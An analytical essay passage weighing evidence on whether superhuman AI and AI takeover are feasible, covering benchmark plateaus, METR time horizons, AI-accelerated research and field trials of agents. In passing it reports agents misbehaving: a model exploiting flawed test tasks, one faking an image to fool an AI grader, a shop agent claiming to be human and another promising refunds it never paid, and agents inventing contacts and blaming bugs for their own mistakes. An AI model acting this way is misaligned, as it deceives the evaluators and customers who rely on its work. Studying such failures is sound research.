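The claim that AI could overpower humanity would be weaker if no AI could plan, persuade or invent much better than the best people already do. An AI would then have to rely on speed and numbers, as in Karnofsky's argument about copies, rather than on being cleverer. A contest between equally skilled sides depends heavily on which has more resources, and people start with the factories, weapons and power stations.

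Small advantages can still add up. A player who wins 55% of games has about an 82% chance of being ahead after 100 games and more than a 99.9% chance after 1,000. An AI with a slight edge could therefore gain a lot across thousands of separate markets or negotiations if people let it keep competing, but the same edge would help it little in a single decisive confrontation.

The measurements so far fit a mixed pattern, in which the limits on performance are high where the rules are fixed and results are quick to check, and low where chance or chaos dominates. If that pattern held generally, AI might far exceed people at software and engineering but only slightly at long-range strategy. The claim that superhuman AI is achievable would then be nearly true, but the exceptions could be enough to refute it. Takeover would depend less on how clever the AI was than on whether its opponents had equally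 good engineering tools, and on whether those tools helped attack or defence more.

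## Plateaus in measured capability

If low ceilings on performance were common, AI progress would slow and then stop, however much developers spent. Since 2024, commentators have said more than once that this was happening.

### What would count as a plateau

A plateau is a lasting stall in measured capability that isn't caused by a test running out of hard tasks. How long the stall must last depends on how fast capability was growing before and how precise the measurements are. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. It has recently doubled about every four months, so half a year without a new record is one and a half missed doublings, which might only reflect a gap between releases. Measurements of individual models are also very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*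 (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a range of more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress. After an 18-month stall, the best model's time horizon would be about 1/23 of what the old trend predicted, and even measurements this rough could detect that gap.

The stall should also appear on several measures, built by different people from different kinds of task, because scores on any single measure can stop rising for reasons unrelated to AI capability. In spring 2026 TakeoverBench's *Benchmarks*, a page that tracks dangerous abilities, listed the top scores on tests of chemistry, persuasion and self-copying as unchanged for 13 months. Two of the three scores came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than a year old, so the most likely explanation is that nobody had submitted newer models. The page also showed no progress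 on METR's time horizon for four months, although METR had published a much higher figure in February.

For a plateau to count as evidence, the tests must still contain tasks that the best systems fail. Scores on a fixed set of questions flatten as they approach 100%, even if the underlying ability keeps improving. Switching to a harder test makes room for improvement again, but the old and new scores can't be compared because, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out, nobody can say how much harder the new test is.

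Finally, the inputs must still be growing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, though estimates for recent years range from 1.5-fold to nearly 12-fold. It also reports an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Revenue has also grown. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

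### Running short of chips

A stall caused by a shortage of power, chips or money is a different thing. Suppose that capability rises in step with the logarithm of effective computing power, meaning computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. On the estimates above, effective computing power grows 4.5 × 3 = 13.5-fold a year. If chip supplies held the growth in hardware to 1.5-fold a year, it would still grow 4.5-fold, and progress would continue at

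log 4.5 / log 13.5 = 58%

of its former pace. A horizon that doubled every four months would double every seven. The real slowdown would probably be worse, since researchers need chips to test new algorithms. But superhuman AI would still be on its way, only later. A shortage bears on whether it is possible only if it is permanent, and then mainly on versions of the premise like Carlsmith's, which requires that building such systems be affordable as well as possible.

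If capability stopped improving while effective computing power kept growing 13.5-fold a year, that would be evidence against present methods. Checking for this requires plotting capability against inputs rather than time, which outsiders can seldom do because companies keep their inputs secret. In November 2026 OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models after pre-training had improved over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and pre-training is the stage in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. OpenAI suggested that other companies publish the same data (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #197*). The data would be more useful if they included the computing power used for each model.

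Companies may also slow down on purpose. After several hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. If they did slow down, capability would flatten for reasons unrelated to whether further progress is possible.

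### When the date passes

Even without any graph, somebody who expected superhuman AI by a certain year learns something when the year passes without it. Suppose she is 80% sure that superhuman AI is possible, and gives even odds that, if it is possible, somebody will have built it by then. She should expect a disappointing outcome with probability

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

In 0.4 of that 0.6, superhuman AI is possible and merely late. Her confidence therefore falls to 0.4 / 0.6, or 67%. More generally, if she starts with confidence *p* and gives a chance *f* that the machine arrives in time if it is possible, waiting in vain leaves her at

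*p*(1 − *f*) / (1 − *pf*).

Her confidence would end at 78% if *f* were 10% and at 29% if *f* were 90%. A bold forecast lowers the forecaster's confidence more when it fails, which is a reason to take bold forecasts seriously as tests. If she gave even odds again for each further stretch of waiting, her confidence would be 50% after the second stretch, 33% after the third and 20% after the fourth.

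This calculation ignores how much AI progressed before the date, which also matters. Suppose she thinks progress has a one in four chance of stalling by the date if superhuman AI is possible but late, and a three in four chance if it is impossible. If the date passes and progress has stalled, her confidence that superhuman AI is possible falls to 0.10 / 0.25 = 40%. If the date passes and progress is still strong, her confidence rises to 0.30 / 0.35 = 86%, which is higher than where she began. A proponent whose date has passed can therefore reasonably become more confident that superhuman AI is possible, provided that they would have become much less confident if progress had stalled.

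### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt its tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people need for a task. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR warns that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone, since agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people.

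The method works well when the agent succeeds on short tasks and fails on long ones, with the crossover somewhere in between. It breaks down when the agent succeeds on nearly everything, because the crossover then depends on a few of the longest tasks or lies beyond them all. In January 2026 METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks the enlarged set was "nearly saturated", according to a progress report by METR (2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts only five of the 228 tasks as taking people 16 hours or longer. This is why METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

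Cheating makes these measurements even less reliable, because a few runs can decide the result at this level. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited flaws in some of the tasks. METR estimated its time horizon at about 11 hours if the cheating runs counted as failures, about 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

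These numbers could conceal a real plateau. If every new model had a true horizon of 20 hours, measurements would scatter widely around 20, and the highest one so far would tend to keep rising for a while. Because people pay attention to records, this could look like improvement. It would be just as easy to miss real progress, since models might advance from 20 hours to 200 with no change in their measured results if the test had no harder tasks.

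The past trend cannot settle in advance whether a plateau is near. If a horizon *H* is growing towards a ceiling *K* along a logistic curve, its rate of growth is

*r*(1 − *H*/*K*),

where *r* is the rate at the start. With a ceiling of 160 hours, a model at 16 hours would still be improving at 90% of the original rate, so a four-month doubling time would have lengthened to less than four and a half months. Nobody could see that in the data. METR has found no sign of slowing, and for the same reason it doesn't try to estimate a ceiling, since tiny differences in the early data would produce wildly different answers.

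METR's time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily each time the human working time doubles. He found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Steadily improving models would therefore seem to speed up within the 2-to-30-minute range and slow down beyond it. The leading models passed 30 minutes in about 2025 and their horizons kept doubling at least as fast, so this later growth is more impressive than it looks on METR's graph.

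The trend does hold under other ways of analysing the data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in METR's human completion times and for people who failed the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could still be biased if METR's strongest programmers attempted its hardest tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

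In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure", and both descriptions are fair. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are much weaker when a task needs judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

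A likely reason is that developers improve models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, and computers can rarely check whether a research direction is promising. Judgment of this kind is the most plausible place for a plateau to appear. A plateau there would also matter for takeover, because METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, found agents significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary than at software projects that would take experts days or weeks. One poor result doesn't establish a plateau, though, and nobody has yet run the new judgment tasks on several generations of models. If scores on them stayed near zero for 18 months while coding improved, that would be good evidence that present methods can produce only some of the abilities both premises depend on.

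### Two plateaus that did not last

In November 2024 Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Other news reports that month described new models that disappointed their makers. Developers had already begun to spend more on reinforcement learning and on letting models reason at length before answering, and the measured trends did not flatten. For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from scores on many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. The article also reports a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of the index.

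Five points on the index correspond roughly to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, so 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months. This matches METR's own figure, but the two are not fully independent because Epoch and METR use some of the same kinds of task.

Anyone who concluded from the 2024 reports that AI as a whole had stalled was wrong. Sutskever made a narrower claim, which may well have been right, and OpenAI's perplexity figures bear directly on it. The claim that foreseeable methods will produce superhuman AI was not refuted, since researchers had known about reinforcement learning for decades.

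Doubts about progress arose again in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. METR gave it a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, against 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous best model, and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. When tdo (2025) posted these figures on LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform*, a commenter called the 80% figure strong evidence against the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*, which implied an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year. He could not see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's figure in time. Greenblatt (2025), an AI safety researcher who had thought a 50% horizon of eight hours was possible by then, drew a more measured conclusion in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He noted that the doubling time had shortened to about 135 days, from 185 in 2024, but that much larger training runs had produced no big jumps.

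The commenter was right about the date, but if he took GPT-5 for the start of a plateau, he was wrong. Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of four hours in spring 2026, a few months later than predicted. By then, forecasts had begun to underestimate progress. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one in five chance of less than about 15. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6 had been measured at about 12 hours, she wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

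Scores also rose sharply on two tests where they began very low. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people solve completely, the ARC Prize Foundation gave the best model 0.5% at the launch in March 2026 and GPT-6 Astra 62.7% that September. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, the best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025, and Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of problems fourteen months later, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the Chinese outlet QbitAI (September 2026).

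| Measure | Earlier reading | Later reading | Could it still register a plateau? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon | 2 h 17 min (August 2025) | At least 16 h (spring 2026) | Only with the longer tasks added in November 2026 |
| METR's 80% horizon | 25 min (August 2025) | 4 h (spring 2026) | Yes, though not for long |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 (August 2025) | 167 (September 2026) | Yes, if Epoch keeps adding harder tests |
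| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | Barely. Astra scored 99.9% with software designed by OpenAI to manage its memory |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | No |

The ratings come from Epoch's page on GPT-6 Astra and its table of earlier models. METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, so its time horizons are only roughly comparable.

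Once AI systems can solve a test like FrontierMath, the harder problems left are ones nobody has solved. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, and that Anthropic has since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If this is true, there is no sign of a ceiling at human level in mathematics. But answers are easier to check in mathematics than in any other field, so this is weak evidence about the others.

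### Success on real research tasks

The most serious evidence for some kind of plateau comes from the AI companies themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, updated in November 2026, estimates how often agents finish its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October, the share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs finished models. OpenAI warns that researchers may have handed over different tasks as the models improved.

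In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such figures that agents' performance on real work lags far behind their benchmark results. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for vague instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons projected from the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

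A rough calculation from OpenAI's four figures shows why the choice of 80% matters a great deal. It places each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a doubling scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) and assumes, as METR does, that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time task length doubles.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
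| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon barely moved. The last row is uncertain because it extends the line to tasks much shorter than those in the data, but it is close to Naam's figure. It suggests that agents have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. On METR's tidy tasks the 50% and 80% horizons have risen together, so the divergence probably comes from the unclear goals, missing context and broken tools found in real work. Failures from these causes don't depend much on task length.

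The value of a 50% success rate depends on who checks the work. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* includes the point that this rate is transformative for a programmer who reviews everything and discards the failures, but disastrous for a company whose AI deals with customers directly. An AI trying to seize power would have no friendly reviewer, so a lasting plateau in reliability would weaken the claim that AI could overpower humanity more than the claim that superhuman AI is achievable. Four months of slow growth is too short to count as a lasting plateau.

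The newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, fits the pattern. Released in late November 2026, it does very well on published tests, but Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* found that most users' reactions were negative, largely because the model is bad at working out what they want.

### When AI does the research

A plateau could fail to appear because AI systems help to push it back. Whether they can depends, as in Benthall's model of a self-improving system, on how quickly further gains get harder. Suppose that doubling all the research ever done on AI software raises its quality by *r* doublings, that AI does all the research, and that the hardware is fixed. Each doubling of quality then doubles the research the AI gets through in a year, but the next doubling of quality takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research. The time between doublings is therefore multiplied, at each step,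 by

2^(1/*r*) / 2.

If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, so a first doubling that takes a year is followed by one that takes 8.5 months and then one that takes six, and the doublings keep getting faster. If *r* is one half, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the doublings take one year, two years, then four, and progress slows even with tireless AI researchers.

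The philosopher David Thorstad argues for the second picture in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He says good ideas become harder to find, and his main example is computer chips. Keeping up the doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But that is only a little over four doublings of effort, and density doubled about twenty times during those decades. In the model's terms, *r* was well above 1, so if chips had been able to design chips, their growing numbers and speed would have outpaced the growing difficulty. A better argument in the same paper is that huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest increases in performance, so a doubling of hardware or software is a much smaller step in intelligence. Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. If AI did half of the work instantly and people still did the other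 half at their old pace, research would only double in speed.

The best evidence on the automation of AI research comes from an index that Anthropic published in September 2026. According to the index, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, compared with under 1% in February. Claude models made the ratings, which is a reason for caution, and leading the work doesn't mean doing it well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from then-unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results.

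Anthropic has also named a threshold, the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Before reaching it, Anthropic plans to protect its models better against theft and monitor its own development work more closely. In August it said it had not reached the threshold and invited METR to check. METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier version of the company's case in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey.

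METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the result of 11 weeks' work, estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. On a simple reading, AI alone would then account for a speed-up of about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7, just short of the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning line.

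This striking result exceeds Greenblatt's forecast for this year, which Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls as a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3. There are good reasons for caution, though. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Naam thinks part of the rise is Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Zvi replies that the acceleration is clearest in models Anthropic has not released, which outsiders' graphs leave out.

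METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but its own material contains a hint of one. Staff who use Anthropic's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, while measured progress has increased by a factor of only 1.9. Most of the difference is probably exaggeration, since people judge their own speed badly. The figures also cover different periods, as the 12 describes the latest model and the 1.9 covers a whole year. But some of the difference could reflect Thorstad's point. Kwa, a METR researcher who stresses that colleagues disagree with him, similarly argues that a large increase in the amount of code need not bring an equal increase in research, because people can try more ideas and still find good ones about as often.

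If returns are diminishing fast, the speed-up should stall near its present level as AI takes over more of the work. If the share of research that Claude leads doubled during 2027 and the capability index rose no faster than in 2026, that would strongly support Thorstad. He would find it very hard to explain an index rising three or four times as fast as before 2025.

### Markers for 2027 and after

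Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI and computing power, said in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum that he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". This could happen because companies could raise spending on reinforcement learning extremely quickly only while it was a small part of their budgets. If its share of computing power rose from 2% to 50% in a year when total computing power grew 4.5-fold, the computing power used for reinforcement learning would grow more than a hundredfold. After that it could grow only about as fast as the total, so part of the recent pace of progress may be a one-off.

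Other forecasters expect rapid progress to continue. In the original *AI 2027* scenario, AI could by the end of 2027 complete software tasks that take people more than a year, though its team has since pushed its dates back. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Zvi thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts AI that improves itself without human help less than a year away. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) forecasts that, on current trends, AI could sometime in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks.

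That last marker is less useful than it sounds. If a horizon of 16 hours in spring 2026 doubles every four months, it will reach about 600 hours, or 15 working weeks, by the end of 2027. If it doubles every seven months, the average pace from 2019 to 2025, it will reach 128 hours, or just over three working weeks. Both paths would fulfil Anthropic's forecast, and the second would also fulfil Ord's. Their endpoints differ by less than a factor of five, which METR could not reliably distinguish with intervals as wide as the one for Opus 4.6. A true plateau at 16 hours would be almost 40 times below the faster path, which would be plain even with poor measurements, provided that METR by then had enough tasks that take people several weeks. Ord's forecast would be easier to check if he said what doubling time counts as "appreciable".

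Suppose such a plateau lasted 18 months on several measures while computing power and spending kept growing. Someone who is 60% sure that present methods will produce superhuman AI might give that plateau a 10% chance if she is right and a 50% chance if she is wrong. Her confidence would then fall to 0.06 / 0.26, or 23%. She may also be 95% sure that superhuman AI is possible by some method. The plateau would be weaker evidence against that claim, because she might think it 35% likely if the claim is true and 50% likely if it is false. She would still be 93% sure afterwards.

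## Field trials of autonomous agents

The tests behind those trends give an AI agent a well-defined task in a controlled environment. In a field trial, the agent does a real job, or a close copy of one, mostly on its own. If agents kept failing at such jobs while their test scores rose, the scores would be a poor guide to whether superhuman AI is coming.

A failed trial counts directly against the feasibility premise only if the agent lacked the ability to do the work. An agent may also fail because its tools are poor, for example if it has to operate a computer by looking at screenshots. It may lack permission to spend money or sign a contract, or people may be unable to check its output as fast as it arrives. Better software, a larger budget or a more trusting employer can remove these obstacles.

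### Paid freelance projects

The broadest trial of agents working alone is the *Remote Labor Index*, for which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on the job platform Upwork, along with the original briefs and files. The projects include floor plans, animated advertisements, jewellery designs and data reports. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few had taken over 100 hours. An agent receives the brief and files and does the project. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

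In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects. These were cheaper than average, worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total. The best score has since risen quickly.

| Date | Best agent | Share of projects completed | Number out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
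| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last figure comes from the 10 November leaderboard, as reported in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. The runner-up, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 21.3%.

Most of the early failures seem to come from a lack of ability. Mazeika and colleagues found that 46% of the agents' submissions were of poor quality and 36% were incomplete, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The agents' tools also affected the results. GPT-5 completed four projects by typing commands and only two by clicking through a graphical desktop, though such small numbers prove little. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original spending limit as $30 per project.

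The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with Scale AI, considerably improved the set-up for the July results. According to its *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents now had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. The spending limit rose to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Some of the rise between October and July therefore reflects better conditions. The jump since then is harder to explain that way, because Fable 5.1, the immediate predecessor of the current leader, scored 17.9% on the November leaderboard.

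The Center for AI Safety says the score doubles every three months, which matches four doublings in about thirteen months. Another doubling would take it to 83%, after which it could not double again because it cannot exceed 100%.

The July results suggest that trials of real work may greatly overstate agents' abilities if they rely on AI graders. The organisers built an AI judge, tuned it on older models, and found that it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, whereas human graders had passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its 3D model was crude. Anybody who opened the 3D model would have seen this, but the judge was bad at operating the software.

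METR's time horizon is based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. On the index, however, success did not fall as the human working time rose. Models did some work in minutes that would take a person hours, such as digital art, but failed at jobs a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music. A time horizon measured on software tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how much other work AI can do.

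In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the index's projects are well defined and largely self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could take over whole professions. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to clients, working in a team or waiting months for results. Hong (2026), their colleague at Epoch AI, ran a more demanding test in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* He gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One of the six was Fable 5.2, which completes 41% of freelance projects. The difference is probably because a freelancer's brief contains nearly everything needed to do the job, while an employee has to know what the organisation cares about.

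### Shops and open-ended goals

The bankrupt shopkeeper from the discussion of Duhem's problem has a real counterpart. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model named Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees goad it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic wrote that it "would not hire Claudius", but that most of the failures had clear remedies, some in the set-up and some in better models.

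Popper allowed this kind of rescue because it makes a testable prediction, that a better-equipped shopkeeper will do better, and Anthropic tested it. For the second phase it used newer models and gave them better tools. The shop became profitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, although legal hurdles and manipulation by customers were still a problem. In one case the agents were keen to agree to buy onions at a fixed price months ahead, until a member of staff told them that a 1958 American law forbids it. Since the models and the tools changed together, nobody can say how much each contributed. The remaining failures look more like poor judgment than poor tools, because the agents had the means to refuse a bad deal.

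Andon Labs also runs a simulated version, which holds the tools fixed. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each model $500 and a virtual vending machine, and charged it $2 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with $2,218 on average, while the one person who tried ended with $844. But every model had some runs that collapsed. Agents misread delivery dates and forgot orders, and one wrote to the FBI to report the daily fee as a crime. The collapses did not coincide with the model's memory filling up, so a lack of storage doesn't explain them. In a later version that lasts a simulated year, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026, while Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn roughly $63,000. The model made some of its money by promising customers refunds it did not pay, which a real shop could not do for long.

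The AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, is more open-ended than a shop trial. Since April 2025 it has given several agents a computer each, a shared chat and a goal, and let the public watch. The first agents raised about $2,000 for charity in a few weeks. The next goal was to hold an event, and 23 people came to a San Francisco park for it, with human helpers doing what the agents couldn't. Progress was slow because the agents kept misclicking and sometimes blamed bugs for their own mistakes, which was partly due to their tools. They also invented facts, including a list of 93 contacts for the event. In December 2025, agents whose goal was to perform acts of kindness sent unsolicited emails to well-known programmers, at least one of whom was furious, and the organisers told the agents to stop. These agents now work under restrictions too, and although the restrictions are proper,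 the trial can't show what the agents would manage without them.

More recent trials of this sort are informal. Ethan Mollick, a business professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* reports that the model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for people who sell equipment to local governments. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to write the first issues. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI, defining AGI as being as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. But a business plan with sample issues falls far short of a year of revenue, and the shop trials suggest that agents start to struggle once they have customers.

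### Developers at work

Other trials leave people in charge and measure uplift, the gain in their performance from using AI. In the best known, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR recruited 16 experienced programmers, who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of about five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards thought it had saved 20%, but they took 19% longer with it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The tools of early 2025 lacked enough context on these projects, which averaged over a million lines of code and had strict, largely unwritten standards, and the programmers rejected more than half of what the AI wrote.

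METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Ten programmers from the first trial were now about 18% faster with AI, and 47 new ones about 4% faster, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought these figures were probably too low. Many participants no longer wanted to work without AI, which made it difficult to find programmers for the comparison group. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI, so the remaining tasks were presumably those on which it helped least. People had also started running several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long any one task took. METR concluded that it had to redesign the experiment. The slowdown found in the first trial had lasted less than a year.

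*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technical chief asked everyone to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues accept). The developers could use AI tools with no spending limit. The study compared the change in each developer's output after they first used AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

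Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The order to double output made little immediate difference. Developers' output rose about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it longer, almost doubling after nine months. Because other things also changed at the company, He et al.'s main estimate is that AI itself multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods put the gain at only about 14% and 18%, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. The pull requests also got larger, so developers were probably not just splitting their work to hit the target. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but an uncertain 12% in older ones, where METR's volunteers had also struggled.

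Output reached its target partly because people checked it less closely. By the end, AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests. The number of pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68% of them, down from 89%, and wrote comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The share of changes that the company later had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a collapse in quality, though this measure would miss slower damage.

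Oversight rather than ability was becoming the limit in this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a milder version of the same thing in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was a median of 8 points lower, although the gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor instead of by pull request. Removing a slow human reviewer lets a company finish useful work faster, but makes it less likely to notice an agent doing something it shouldn't.

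### What lasting failure would show

Few of the failures in these trials have lasted two years, and only poor judgment on tasks with no clearly stated goal has persisted across several kinds of work. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's assessment that its newest model still shows "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating how new an idea is.

Lasting failure at real work would be stronger evidence against the feasibility premise than success would be for it. The freelance index requires only work as good as one competent professional's, while the premise is that AI can be far better than the best people at nearly everything. A model that completed all 240 projects would still be far from that level, and a series of models that stalled at half of them would be much further away.

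Suppose someone is 60% sure that present methods will produce superhuman AI. She thinks the index has a 5% chance of still being below 60% at the end of 2028 if she is right, and a 50% chance if she is wrong. If it is below 60%, her confidence falls to 0.03 / 0.23, or 13%. If it is 60% or higher, her confidence rises only to 0.57 / 0.77, or 74%. The result justifies changes this large only if budgets and tools keep improving, so that the remaining failures reflect a lack of ability, and if people keep doing the grading. She might reasonably make her forecast stricter after a year in which the score went from 2.5% to 41%.

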